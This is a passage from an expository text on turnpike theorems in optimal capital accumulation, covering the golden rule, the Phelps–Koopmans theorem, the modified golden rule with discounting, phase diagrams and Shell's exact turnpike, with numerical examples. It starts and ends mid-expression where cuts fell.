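| What it achieves | αᵀ W(k*) | T u(c̄) − D |
| Most that any period allows | Value of stock grows by a factor α | Utility plus value of added stock equals u(c̄) |
| Effect of a period more than ε away | Growth factor falls to λα or less | Credit falls by ℓ or more |
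| Ceiling on the best plan | λ^τ αᵀ pk₀ | T u(c̄) + p̄(k₀ − k_T) − τℓ |
| What cancels | αᵀ | T u(c̄) |
| Bound on τ | ln(pk₀ / W(k*)) / ln(1/λ) | (D + p̄(k₀ − k_T)) / ℓ |

Radner's proof multiplies across periods because his agent's stock compounds, while this one adds because utility is summed over time. The comparison path is also harder to construct. In von Neumann's economy, only the proportions of the stock matter, so an agent can reach the ray by throwing goods away. The golden rule also fixes the size of the stock, so an agent that starts with too little must build up. A lemma of Gale's shows that an agent can get from one stock to another in a finite number of periods if it can make each of them grow in every good at once.

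The inequality also implies Koopmans's ceiling for plans without an end date. No such plan can gain more than p̄k₀, the value of its initial stock, relative to the golden rule. For an initial stock of 8, that is 4.6 units of log utility. The inequality also implies that a plan that spends infinitely many periods far from k̄ accumulates an infinite loss. Any plan that does not fall infinitely far behind the golden rule, which Gale called a "good" programme, must therefore converge to it.

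### When many paths break even

With several goods, the golden rule is the highest utility the agent can obtain in a period while ending it with at least the stocks it began with. If production has no increasing returns and the agent can make some stock grow in every good, there are prices p̄ for which

u + p̄(y − x) ≤ ū

for every feasible way of turning opening stocks x into closing stocks y with utility u. Here ū is golden-rule utility. The proof then goes through as before, with one gap. It bounds the time the agent spends away from *activities that break even* at these prices, and several different activities may do so. As in the final-stock problem, the set of them is the von Neumann facet.

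If the facet is a single point, that point is the golden rule and the earlier bound holds. With one good, the theorem holds even if utility is linear, because it concerns only the stock. The first bracket of the value loss is then zero, so any level of consumption gives zero loss, but only at the stock k̄.

Suppose that trees give the most timber per year of growth if the owner fells them at age three. On the golden rule, the owner keeps a third of the land under trees of each age and fells the oldest third every year. If all the trees are instead the same age, the owner fells everything every third year and nothing in between. When the value of timber is linear in the amount, the two forests earn the same on average, and at golden-rule prices neither incurs a loss in any year. The same-age forest can therefore cycle forever without approaching the golden rule. In the grain-and-tools economy,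 by contrast, an imbalance grew until the agent had to leave stock idle.

If extra timber is worth less when the harvest is large, uneven felling yields less total value, so the owner has a reason to even out the ages of the trees. Khan and Piazza prove turnpike theorems for a forest of this type, for finite plans whose first and last age structures are given. They rely on a condition that holds exactly when every good programme converges to the golden rule. In the example above, this condition fails when value is linear.

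As with final stocks, the theorem survives in a weaker form under McKenzie's condition that every path that stays on the facet for ever converges to the golden rule. William Brock showed in 1970 that even without this condition, the agent's *average* stock over time still approaches the golden-rule stock if the golden rule is unique. The cycling forest is an example, since over any three years an average of a third of the land is at each age.

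Machines make such cases common because a stock of machines becomes the same number of older machines a period later, with no diminishing returns in that step. Assuming a one-point facet is therefore more often convenient than realistic.

### Samuelson's hanging chain

Samuelson (1965), in *A catenary turnpike theorem involving consumption and the golden rule*, studied the finite problem with consumption and named his theorem after the catenary, the curve of a chain hanging between two posts. Chu reports that Koopmans and McKenzie rewrote articles of their own after it appeared.

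The value loss shows where the curve comes from. If the agent must start and finish with given stocks, maximising total utility is the same as minimising total value loss. Let x = k − k̄ be the distance from the golden rule. Close to it, the loss in each period is approximately

½ a x² + ½ b (dx/dt)²

where a = p̄ |f″(k̄)| reflects how sharply returns diminish and b = |u″(c̄)| how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption. The agent wants to be near k̄, but it also wants to avoid changing its stock quickly, because a quick change means a feast or a famine. Balancing the two gives

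d²x/dt² = γ² x, with γ² = a/b

The solutions combine e^(γt) and e^(−γt). One term grows and the other fades, at the same rate. Khan and Piazza describe a pair of roots with opposite signs as the mathematical core of what Samuelson set out to show, first for final stocks. When both ends are the same distance x₀ from the golden rule, the plan is

x(t) = x₀ cosh(γ(t − T/2)) / cosh(γT/2)

where cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, and that is the formula for a hanging chain.

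The optimal path moves from the required starting stock toward the golden rule, then away from it to the required final stock. If both required stocks are above the golden rule, the stock falls and then rises, and if both are below, it rises and then falls. With a longer horizon, the path gets closer to the golden rule and stays near it for a larger share of the time. With log utility and a stock of 20 at both ends, for example, the stock halfway through is about 18.5 for a horizon of 50 periods, 17.5 for 100 and 17.2 for 200.

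Unlike a real chain, which touches the ground if it is long enough, this plan only gets closer and closer to the golden rule. The formula is an approximation that holds near the golden rule, so a plan that starts from a stock of 1 will not trace an exact catenary.

### Holding too much for ever

An agent below the golden rule has to give up some consumption to reach it, whereas an agent that stays above it forever could consume more now and no less at any later date.

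Suppose that from some date on, an agent's stock is always at least k̄ + α, where α is a positive amount. At that date, let it consume α units out of its stock, on top of what it had planned. Afterwards let it keep its stock exactly α below the original path. The two stocks then change by the same amount in every period, so consumption on the new path differs from the old only by

m(k − α) − m(k)

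Both stocks are at or above k̄, where a larger stock supports less consumption, so the difference is never negative. The agent gains α at once and loses nothing later. A path that can be improved in this way is *inefficient*, and the result is the Phelps–Koopmans theorem. According to *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012), Phelps conjectured it in 1962, Koopmans found the proof, and Phelps published it in 1965.

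An agent that holds a stock of 27 forever consumes 1.65 a period. It could instead consume an extra 9.8 units today and 1.72 in every later period. If each period is a generation, every generation gains, including the present one. The Nobel committee highlighted this result, writing that "all generations may, under certain conditions, gain from changes in the savings rate".

The theorem needs the margin α because, if the stock stays above 17.2 but falls towards it, there is no fixed amount that the agent can remove permanently. The theorem does not settle whether such a path is wasteful, but Cass gave a complete test for wasteful paths in 1972. Efficiency alone is a weak reason to choose a plan. Consuming the entire stock in the first period and nothing afterwards is efficient, because any other plan would give the agent less in that period.

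The improvement also depends on there being no end date. The improved path has α less stock at every later date, so on a finite horizon the agent also finishes with less. If it must hand over a stock of 27 on the last day, its stock has to rise above 17.2 before then, and this is not wasteful. Nor is it wasteful for the final-stock planner to hold 89.4 units. It could consume 72 of them at once and 1.72 a period afterwards, but it values only its final stock and would lose most of it.

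The proof relies on diminishing returns, which keep m(k) falling at every stock above the golden rule. Mitra and Ray proved that the theorem holds in general if and only if m(k) never rises between the smallest golden-rule stock and the largest sustainable one. Suppose a big factory becomes worthwhile at a large stock, so that m(k) falls, then rises for a short stretch without regaining its first peak. They construct a plan that stays just above the golden rule for many periods, climbs into the range where m is rising, stays there for a long time, then drops back and repeats the cycle. Its stock is always above the golden rule by a fixed margin, but the plan is efficient. A rival plan with slightly less stock produces less in the upper range after replacing wear. To match the original plan's consumption, it must use up some of its stock, and the gap between the two stocks widens with each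 cycle until the rival has no capital left. Holding a *constant* stock above the smallest golden rule is still inefficient, whatever the technology.

The Phelps-Koopmans theorem matters most to a planner who values later consumption as much as earlier consumption. In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray quotes Tapan Mitra's view that, with diminishing returns, the theorem "has no interest for discounted optimization theory". A planner who discounts settles at a capital stock below the golden-rule level anyway.

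## Discounting the future: the modified golden rule

An agent with a positive discount rate ρ does not want to stay at the golden-rule stock. In the common example, it could consume 11.1 of its 17.2 units now and keep the other 6.1, which would leave it 0.20 less to consume in every later period. At a discount rate of 0.05, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing 0.20/0.05, or 4 units, today, so the agent is better off consuming the 11.1 units, though one that dislikes uneven consumption would spread them over many periods.

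The agent gains by running down its stock until the last unit adds 0.05 to the consumption it can sustain. The stock at that point is the modified-golden-rule stock.

### How fast consumption should grow

Suppose the agent consumes one small unit less per worker now, holds it as stock for a short time h, and then consumes what it has become. Over that time the unit produces f′(k)h of extra output, loses δh to wear, and shrinks by nh because more workers share it. Waiting takes a fraction ρh off the value of the proceeds. If consumption has grown in the meantime, an extra unit is also worth less than before, by θ times that growth. On a best plan the agent can't gain from this exchange or from its reverse, so the gains and losses cancel:

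f′(k) − δ − n − ρ − θ × (growth rate of consumption) = 0

Solving for growth gives the Keynes–Ramsey rule:

growth rate of consumption per worker = (f′(k) − n − δ − ρ) / θ

The Keynes–Ramsey rule for consumption growth bears John Maynard Keynes's name because he gave Ramsey a verbal argument for Ramsey's saving rule. When the discount rate ρ is zero, the two rules agree, since differentiating the saving rule with respect to time gives the growth rule.

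Groth (2017), in *Optimal capital accumulation*, derives the same balance of loss and gain for a planner who allocates consumption among generations. Today's young consume a unit less, and the next period's young receive whatever that unit has grown into.

With log utility (θ = 1) and a stock of 8, an extra unit produces 0.083 a period and loses 0.05 to wear, a net return of 0.033. An agent that does not discount should let its consumption grow by 3.3% a period. With a discount rate of 0.03, growth falls to 0.3%, and with a discount rate of 0.05, consumption should shrink by 1.7% a period. Doubling θ to 2 halves each of these rates. Consumption rises if the net return exceeds the discount rate and falls if it is lower, and θ affects only how fast.

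### Four costs of holding one more unit

In the long run, consumption per worker grows at the rate g of technical progress. Setting growth equal to g in the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives the condition for the modified-golden-rule stock k*, measured per unit of labour adjusted for its skill:

f′(k*) = n + δ + ρ + θg

The left side is what the last unit of stock produces in a period. The right side is what it costs to hold that unit for a period:

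- **Wear, δ.** Part of the unit wears out, and the agent has to replace it.
- **New workers, n.** A growing workforce needs equipment, so the agent must invest more just to keep the same stock per worker.
- **Waiting, ρ.** The agent could consume the unit now, and it values the same utility less when it comes a period later.
- **Rising consumption, θg.** Technical progress makes the agent richer later, when an extra unit will be worth less to it.

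Koopmans explained the curvature of the utility function as giving more weight to an extra unit of consumption in a poor generation than in a rich one. If technology makes each generation richer than the last, saving transfers consumption from poorer people to richer ones, and θg measures how much the planner dislikes that.

The n term appears here because the planner adds up utility per worker, whatever the size of each generation. If the planner instead multiplies utility by the number of workers, larger future generations count for more. This extra weight exactly offsets the additional capital needed to equip them, and n drops out. Groth calls the first approach discounted average utilitarianism and the second discounted utilitarianism.

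The four terms can be added together only in continuous time, or when all the rates are small. With discrete periods they compound, and the difference can matter in models where a period lasts a generation. In Groth's example, where a period is about thirty years, the discount rate is 0.037 and population growth is 0.27. These add up to 0.307 but compound to 0.317.

Without technical progress, the θg term is zero, so curvature has no effect on the stock. At a discount rate of 0.03, the common example gives k* = 8.5 whether θ is 0.5, 1 or 2. If technology instead improves by 2% a period, the stock is 7.1 at θ = 0.5, 6.1 at θ = 1 and 4.6 at θ = 2. Even without technical progress, curvature affects how quickly the agent reaches k*. An agent with linear utility moves there as fast as it can.

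Technical progress also raises the return required at the ordinary golden rule, to n + δ + g. The modified golden rule has the smaller capital stock if ρ + θg is greater than g, which always holds when ρ is positive and θ is at least 1. When θ is below 1, ρ must exceed (1 − θ)g. Otherwise utility grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it, and the discounted total over an endless horizon has no upper limit.

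### What impatience does to the stock

In the common example, the only costs of holding a unit are wear and waiting:

| Discount rate ρ | Cost of holding one more unit, δ + ρ | Stock k* | Output | Consumption | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 17.2 | 2.58 | 1.72 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 8.5 | 2.04 | 1.62 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 11% |

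Impatience cuts the stock much more than it cuts consumption. A discount rate of 0.03 halves the stock but lowers consumption by only 6%. At 0.10, the stock is down 81% and consumption 23%.

The gap is so wide because an impatient agent gives up the least productive units first. Near the golden rule, an extra unit produces barely more than it loses to wear, so giving it up hardly reduces the consumption the agent can sustain. The 11.1 units between 6.1 and 17.2 add only 0.018 each, on average, to that consumption.

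A discount rate of 2% cuts the stock to 10.4, just as population growth of 2% does without discounting. But the impatient agent consumes 1.66 a period, against 1.45 per worker in the growing population, which must use some of its output to equip new workers.

Discounting cuts the stock more when the stock is durable or when returns diminish slowly. If the stock wore out at 1% a period instead of 5%, a discount rate of 0.03 would cut it from 192 to 24, and consumption from 3.85 to 2.65. If output were k^(2/3), with wear back at 5%, the same discount rate would cut the stock by 76% and consumption by 32%. In both cases the stock still falls by a larger percentage than consumption, but consumption falls much more than in the earlier example.

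When agents with different discount rates trade, small differences in patience can lead to very different holdings. Suppose several households lend to firms at the same interest rate and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the interest rate settles at the discount rate of the most patient household. The others discount the future at a higher rate than the interest rate, so they spend their savings down to zero. Ramsey conjectured this in 1928, and Robert Becker verified it in 1980.

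### Reasons for discounting

The discount rate strongly affects the stock, so the reason for choosing one matters. Ramsey objected to discounting on philosophical grounds. Koopmans's *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* describes a school of thought, represented by Peter Bauer, that would leave the balance between generations to people's own saving decisions. According to Groth, if parents care about their children enough to leave bequests, and everyone foresees the future correctly, a competitive economy follows the same path that a planner would choose using the parents' discount rate.

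In 1961 Amartya Sen described a difficulty for this approach that he called the isolation paradox. Suppose that older people care about the whole next generation, not only their own heirs. A bequest to one child then pleases many people, but the parent who makes it weighs only their own satisfaction. Everyone might agree to save more if the others did too, though nobody would do so alone. People deciding separately then give the future less weight than they would if they decided together.

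A less controversial reason for discounting is that there may be no later generations. If the world has a 1% chance of ending in each period, utility 50 periods away has about a 61% chance of occurring, so a planner should discount it at about 0.01 a period. The Stern Review, the British government's 2007 report on the economics of climate change, treated the risk of extinction as the only acceptable reason for discounting and put the rate at no more than 0.001 a year. If a period in the common example is a year, a rate of 0.001 gives a stock of 16.7, 3% below the golden-rule level.

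Groth reports that many economists also defend discounting by arguing that later generations will benefit from better technology. This is a weak argument for a positive ρ, because the θg term already accounts for that benefit.

### One good: what Koopmans and Cass proved

The condition for k* describes a state in which an agent could stay, but it does not show that an agent starting elsewhere should go there. In articles published in 1965, Koopmans and Cass proved that it should. Koopmans showed that for any positive discount rate and any positive starting stock, exactly one plan without an end date is optimal. Under that plan, stock and consumption both rise steadily towards their long-run levels if the stock starts below k*, and both fall steadily towards them if it starts above.

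One case has a simple solution. If θ = 1/3, the exponent in the production function, and the discount rate is 0.05, the best plan for the common example is to consume a quarter of the stock at every moment:

| Period | Stock, starting from 1 | Consumption | Stock, starting from 17.2 | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 17.2 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.31 | 7.4 | 1.84 |
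| 20 | 6.0 | 1.49 | 6.3 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 1.52 | 6.1 | 1.52 |

The proof depends on the choice of initial consumption, because the Keynes–Ramsey rule and the accumulation equation determine everything after it. If the agent starting with a stock of 1 consumed slightly more than 0.25 at first and then followed the rule, its stock would eventually run out. If it consumed slightly less, its stock would climb past 6.1 towards 89.4 while its consumption fell towards zero. Only an initial consumption of exactly 0.25 leads to the modified golden rule.

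The plan that saves too much satisfies the Keynes–Ramsey rule at every moment, so ruling it out also requires a transversality condition. This condition requires the agent to finish with no more stock than it must if the plan has an end date, or the present value of the stock to approach zero over time if it doesn't. In a 1998 interview quoted by Spear and Young, Cass warned that economists too readily assume every optimal plan meets this condition. Ramsey's undiscounted problem is a counterexample, because an agent at the golden rule keeps a stock whose price never falls.

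Koopmans found an optimal path at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. At a negative rate, later utility counts for more than earlier utility, so the agent can always do better by putting off the reward for its saving a little longer. A planner can use a negative rate without intending to. If the population grows and the planner multiplies each generation's utility by its size, with no other discounting, the weight on utility per worker rises over time.

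The stock is the only link between past and future in this model, as Koopmans pointed out. So an agent that follows the best plan for 20 periods and then plans again from the stock it has reached will choose the rest of the same plan.

These late-turnpike theorems are about plans with no last day, but the same trajectories also apply to finite plans. Koopmans observed that any segment of any of these trajectories is the best plan for some finite horizon, given the stocks at its two ends. The trajectory with opening consumption just below 0.25 suits an agent that must hand over a large stock on the last day, and the one with opening consumption just above 0.25 suits an agent that may finish with very little. As the horizon lengthens, the best opening consumption in both cases moves towards 0.25.

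Cass proved the corresponding turnpike theorem in 1966, for a finite planning period with a required final stock. A long plan must spend most of its time where stock and consumption both change slowly. Apart from the extremes of no stock and no consumption, the only such place is near the modified golden rule. The argument works at any positive discount rate.

Cass's adviser at Stanford, Hirofumi Uzawa, told Koopmans that he had a graduate student who had already done the problem. Spear and Young conclude that the two articles probably grew out of ideas that passed between Cass and Koopmans through Uzawa. They also describe how Edmond Malinvaud exposed an error in Koopmans's first version with a counterexample at the Vatican meeting. Cass had not read Ramsey when he wrote his first draft, and later described his article as "an exercise, almost re-creating and going a little beyond the Ramsey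 model".

### Why the value-loss proof weakens

With one good, the two equations can be drawn on a sheet of paper, and the trajectories settle the matter. With many goods there is no such picture, and the natural tool is the value-loss proof that worked without discounting. Its first step survives. Let q = u′(c*) be the price of stock at the modified golden rule, where c* is consumption there. Credit the agent in each period with its utility and with the value of what it adds to its stock, and charge it a rent of ρq on every unit it holds. Its net credit can never exceed what it would get at k*:

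u(c) + q dk/dt − ρqk ≤ u(c*) − ρqk*

This holds because m(k) − ρk, the consumption a stock can sustain less the rent on it, peaks at k*. In each period that an agent is more than ε from k*, it again falls short of this peak by at least a fixed amount ℓ.

Without discounting, an agent that stays away from the turnpike eventually loses more than the one-off loss from moving there. With discounting, later losses count for less, so their total may never exceed that one-off loss. A loss of ℓ in every period for ever is worth only about ℓ/ρ at the start. In the common example with log utility and a discount rate of 0.05, an agent that holds a stock of 8 instead of 6.1 loses at least 0.011 a period. Losses of 0.011 a period for ever total about 0.23 if they begin at once, and about 0.0015 if they begin in period 100.

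So the proof can no longer exclude a plan that stays away from the turnpike forever. If the loss from reaching the turnpike exceeds ℓ/ρ, staying away might lose less, and the comparison is inconclusive.

### Many goods and small discount rates

The theory with many goods therefore took another decade. In 1976 José Scheinkman, and separately Cass and Karl Shell, proved that optimal plans without an end date converge to a stationary state if the discount rate is small enough. Scheinkman first showed that when the discount rate is close to zero, an optimal path must come near the stationary state at least once. He then showed that the path, which is easier to analyse near that state, stays there and converges.

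McKenzie's neighbourhood theorem, which he set out in detail in 1983, covers more technologies but has a weaker conclusion. An optimal path eventually stays close to the turnpike but may not converge to it. His proof replaces the sum of discounted losses with a quantity, G(t), that measures how far the plan is from the turnpike. For each good, he multiplies its price on the turnpike minus its price on the plan by the plan's stock minus the turnpike's stock, and G(t) is the sum of these products. A good's price here is what one more unit is worth to the agent. G(t) can't be negative, because an agent that holds more than the turnpike stock values a further unit less.

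If the plan spends a period more than ε from the turnpike, then, for a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ) a period,

G(t+1) ≤ (1 + ρ) G(t) − ℓ

Each period the plan spends away from the turnpike reduces G by at least ℓ, while discounting lets G grow by up to ρG. Suppose that G starts at 1 and ℓ is 0.02. At a discount rate of 0.01, G must fall by at least 0.01 in each period away. Since G can't go below zero, the plan has to come close to the turnpike within 100 periods. At a discount rate of 0.03, G could grow forever, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the plan ever comes close to the turnpike.

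Under further assumptions about prices, the plan stays in a neighbourhood of the turnpike once it has entered it. The larger the neighbourhood, the higher the discount rate can be. The theorem does not determine what the plan does inside the neighbourhood, where it may settle, cycle or wander. As in the undiscounted theory, convergence to the turnpike itself needs a further condition if several activities break even at turnpike prices.

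How small the discount rate must be depends on the technology and the agent's preferences, so no single threshold applies to every economy.

In some problems the discount rate does not affect whether optimal paths converge. One example is a firm whose profit in each period is the return on its machines minus a cost of changing their number, where large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Over a complete cycle the changes add up to zero, so the firm would do at least as well on average by making none. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio showed in 1986 that in such problems all optimal paths converge to the stationary state, provided there is only one. In other models with several sectors and heavy discounting, optimal paths can cycle for ever.

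### When returns do not always diminish

All these results assume that returns diminish at every scale, but many technologies have increasing returns at first. The first kilometre of a railway is almost useless, while the hundredth may be worth far more. From the late 1970s, several economists studied one-good economies with increasing returns at small stocks and diminishing returns at large ones. In these economies, a patient enough agent still builds up to a modified-golden-rule stock, and a very impatient one consumes its stock until nothing is left. For discount rates in between, the outcome depends on the initial stock. Above a critical level the agent builds up its stock, and below it the agent runs the stock down to zero because the unproductive early stages would last too long.

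An uneven technology can have several stocks that support the same highest consumption. Even then, if an optimal path converges, its limit cannot be above the lowest of these golden-rule stocks. Ray proved this for any positive discount rate, any increasing and continuous utility function, and almost any technology with a largest sustainable stock.

An agent whose stock settles above the lowest golden rule is not following an optimal plan. As in the proof of the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, it can do better by consuming the excess at some late date, here by dropping to the golden-rule stock and staying there. It gains a fixed amount of utility on that date and afterwards consumes at least as much as the level the old path was approaching. Consumption on the old path might have stayed slightly above that level for a while, but if the agent switches late enough, this advantage is too small to outweigh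 the gain.

Mitra and Ray had shown that an efficient path can settle above the lowest golden-rule stock. Ray's result implies that no agent with a positive discount rate would choose such a path, whatever its utility function.

If the utility function is strictly curved, an optimal path always settles down, however irregular the technology, so the limit applies to every such agent. Ray found an exception when utility is not strictly curved. In his example, the golden-rule stock is 1 and supports consumption of a little under 1 a period. The agent instead alternates between a stock of 2 and one of nearly 3, consuming nothing in one period and between 1.7 and 2 in the next. Its average consumption is lower than at the golden rule, and Ray shows that no cycle can raise the average above the golden-rule level. But this agent gets almost no utility from consuming less than its target and very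 little more from exceeding it. Consumption at the golden rule never reaches the target, so the agent keeps a stock two to three times as large to reach it every other period. Ray constructs such an example for every discount rate below about 0.32 a period.

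## How the start and end of the horizon bend the path

An agent rarely starts with the turnpike stock, and it rarely gains by holding that stock on the last day. Over a long horizon, its best plan therefore has three phases. It moves from its starting stock towards the turnpike, stays close to the turnpike for most of the horizon, and then moves away towards a final stock that suits its objective. Control theorists call the first phase the entry arc and the last phase the leaving arc.

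*Optimal capital accumulation* explains why an agent that starts and finishes below the turnpike still benefits from going to it. The agent gives up consumption to build the stock, but gets consumption back when it runs the stock down at the end.

An agent that can't compute the best plan can do almost as well with a comparison path like the one in the value-loss proof. Trélat and Zuazua describe such a path as close to optimal over a long horizon. Faulwasser and Grüne explain how to compute one by solving a short problem that ends at the turnpike and another that starts there, then joining the two solutions with a constant stretch. Lengthening the horizon adds almost no computation.

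### What makes an agent leave

The definition of a turnpike does not require the path to leave the steady state at the end. Faulwasser and Grüne use three versions of their fishery to show what causes it to leave. In the original, the agent fishes the stock down because leftover fish have no value. In the second, the agent is rewarded for the fish that remain, so it accepts worse results along the way to finish with more of them. In the third, the best steady density is 3.64, but the agent must finish at exactly 3.

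In all these cases, the end of the plan doesn't match the turnpike. On the turnpike, the price of the agent's stock is constant. The agent leaves if it must finish with a different stock, or if it values a leftover unit at more or less than that price. If it values leftover units at exactly that price and has no required final stock, it stays until the last day.

### The phase diagram

A phase diagram shows the agent's whole plan on one graph, with the stock k on the horizontal axis and consumption c on the vertical axis. Each point is a state the agent could be in, and the accumulation equation and the Keynes–Ramsey rule determine which way the agent moves from there.

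Take the common example with a discount rate of 0.03. The curve c = k^(1/3) − 0.05k marks the consumption that keeps the stock constant. An agent below the curve consumes less than that, so its stock grows, and an agent above it runs its stock down. A vertical line at the modified-golden-rule stock, 8.5, separates growing from shrinking consumption. The curve and the line cross at a consumption of 1.62, and they divide the diagram into four regions:

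| | Stock below 8.5 | Stock above 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption above the curve | Stock falls, consumption rises | Both fall |
| Consumption below the curve | Both rise | Stock rises, consumption falls |

Agents in the lower left and upper right regions move towards the crossing, at least for a while, and agents in the other two regions move away from it. Exactly one trajectory on each side leads into the crossing, and these two form the stable arm. Two more lead out of it and form the unstable arm. A crossing with one stable and one unstable arm is called a saddle point.

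Suppose an agent starts with a stock of 1 and must hold 20 on the last day. The less it consumes at first, the sooner its stock reaches 20. HET Website uses this to pick out the best plan, the one whose stock reaches 20 exactly on the last day, as the transversality condition requires.

With more time, the agent can consume more at the start and still reach the required final stock. Its path passes closer to the crossing and spends the extra time near it. The path then leaves close to the unstable arm, with the stock growing and consumption shrinking.

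If the agent had to finish with only 2 units, its consumption would start slightly above the stable arm instead. Its stock would climb towards 8.5, stop a little short and then fall, while its consumption rose until the end.

When there is more than one saddle point, the start and end points can also determine which one is the turnpike. In an example with two saddle points, *Entry and leaving arcs of turnpikes* (2023) finds pairs of start and end points for which both remain candidates, and only a further comparison can show which plan is better.

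### How fast the agent arrives and leaves

Close to the crossing, the two equations become simple enough to solve. Let x be the agent's stock minus the turnpike stock k*, and y its consumption minus the turnpike level c*. At k*, an extra unit of stock adds ρ to output after wear, so

dx/dt = ρx − y

dy/dt = −Ax, where A = c* |f″(k*)| / θ

The number A, which measures how strongly a surplus of stock slows the growth of consumption, corresponds to γ² in Samuelson's hanging chain. Trying solutions of the form e^(μt) gives μ² − ρμ − A = 0, which has one negative and one positive root. Their sizes are the rates of approach and departure:

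approach rate = ½ (√(ρ² + 4A) − ρ)

departure rate = ½ (√(ρ² + 4A) + ρ)

Over a long horizon, the gap between the stock and the turnpike is then roughly

x(t) = x₀ e^(−approach rate × t) + x_T e^(−departure rate × (T − t))

where x₀ and x_T are the gaps at the start and the end. With log utility, the common example gives these values:

| Discount rate | Turnpike stock | Approach rate | Departure rate | Periods to halve the opening gap | Periods for the closing gap to double |
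|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.03 | 8.5 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.156 | 0.256 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Without discounting, the two rates are equal, as they were for the hanging chain, because the agent's loss does not depend on whether its stock is rising or falling. The best plan from a stock of 20 to one of 15 is therefore the best plan from 15 to 20 run backwards.

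Discounting breaks this symmetry. The agent gives less weight to losses near the end, so it puts off leaving the turnpike and then moves away quickly. At the start, it approaches the turnpike slowly because the sacrifice comes now and the benefit later. The departure rate exceeds the approach rate by exactly the discount rate, ρ.

Both rates in the table also rise with the discount rate. This is consistent with the point about taking time, because the rise comes from a more impatient agent's smaller turnpike stock, where returns diminish more sharply and A is larger. At ρ = 0.03, that change alone would put both rates at about 0.101. The asymmetry then lowers the approach rate to 0.087 and raises the departure rate to 0.117.

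For example, suppose the agent must start and finish a plan of 100 periods with a stock of 10, which is 1.5 above the turnpike. Twenty periods after the start the gap is about 0.26, and twenty periods before the end it is about 0.14. The agent comes closest to the turnpike around period 56. Without discounting, it would come closest to its turnpike halfway through.

A model with an exact solution shows the same asymmetry. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) studies an agent with log utility whose stock wears out completely each period and who finishes with nothing. If output is k^(1/3) and there is no discounting, the agent saves very nearly a third of its output in every period until the last four, when it saves 32.5%, 30.8%, 25% and then nothing.

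In this model, the starting stock's effect on the logarithm of the stock shrinks to a third of its size each period. The last period's effect on the saving rate shrinks to about a third with each period further from the end. If next period's utility counts for 90% of this period's, the starting stock's effect still shrinks to a third each period, but the last period's effect shrinks to 0.3 of its size with each period further from the end.

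Greater curvature in utility (a higher θ) slows both the approach to the turnpike and the departure from it. At ρ = 0.03, an agent with θ = 2 approaches at a rate of 0.058 and departs at 0.088, while an agent with θ = 1/3 approaches at 0.16 and departs at 0.19. As θ falls towards zero, these rates grow without bound, and only physical limits restrict how fast the agent can move.

### Shell's exact turnpike

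Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, solved the linear case for an agent that can't undo its investment. The agent can't consume its machines and can reduce its stock of them only by letting them wear out, so its consumption in any period is between zero and its whole output.

The solution depends on q, the value of a unit of stock measured in units of consumption. If q is above 1, a unit of output is worth more as stock than as consumption, so the agent saves everything. If q is below 1, the agent consumes everything it produces. It is willing to do some of each only when q = 1, and q can stay at 1 only if the agent holds the modified-golden-rule stock.

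Take the common example with ρ = 0.03, a starting stock of 1 and a horizon of 50 periods, with no requirement on the final stock:

| Periods | What the agent does | Stock | Consumption per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5.5 | Saves all its output | Rises from 1 to 8.5 | 0 |
| 5.5 to 31.2 | Replaces wear and consumes the rest | 8.5 | 1.62 |
| 31.2 to 50 | Consumes all its output | Falls from 8.5 to 3.3 | Jumps to 2.04, then falls to 1.49 |

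In the opening phase, a unit of stock is worth more than a unit of consumption because the agent has so little stock. It is worth 1.44 units of consumption at the start, and its value falls to 1 as the stock grows to 8.5.

The closing phase lasts 18.8 periods because a new machine then has just enough time to pay for itself. At a stock of 8.5, the last unit of stock produces 0.08 a period. As the other machines wear out, the output from each remaining unit rises by about 3.3% a period. Against that, the unit itself loses 5% a period to wear and the agent discounts by 3%. The value of what the unit produces over s periods is therefore

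0.08 × (1 − e^(−0.0467s)) / 0.0467

which equals 1 when s is 18.8. A unit invested any later would return less than it cost. By stopping investment at that point, the agent gets about 10% more from the last 18.8 periods, in discounted consumption, than it would by staying at 8.5. It finishes with 3.3 units only because it can't consume them. If it could turn machines back into consumption, it would hold 8.5 until the last moment and then consume the whole stock.

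Shell called this result an exact turnpike theorem. The agent holds a stock of exactly 8.5 for all but 24.2 periods, whether the horizon is 50 periods or 5,000. Most turnpikes are not exact. In his second lecture, Shell showed that the agent comes close to the turnpike without reaching it if its utility is curved, or if consumption goods and machines come from two sectors that use capital in different proportions. Faulwasser and Grüne report a general result of this kind for smooth problems in which the agent can steer the stock freely near the turnpike.

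For the first 5.5 periods, this agent behaves exactly like one with a terminal-stock objective. Both start with 1 unit, consume nothing and have 8.5 units by then, so an observer could not yet tell which of them values consumption. This agent then starts to consume, while the other keeps saving until it holds 66.5 units in period 50.

A more patient agent saves everything for longer. Without discounting, it would do so for 10.6 periods, until it reached 17.2. With a discount rate of 0.10, it would do so for only 2 periods.

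The match is exact only for linear utility. An agent with θ = 1/3 and a long horizon consumes about 19% of its stock in each period of the approach. It starts by saving 81% of its output, and after 5.5 periods it holds 4.8 units instead of 8.5. It still saves a lot when it has little, but an observer could tell from the first day that it values consumption.

### A reward for the final stock

A simple way to combine the two objectives is to add to the value of consumption a reward of w units for each unit of stock left on the last day:

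∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) c(t) dt + e^(−ρT) w k(T)

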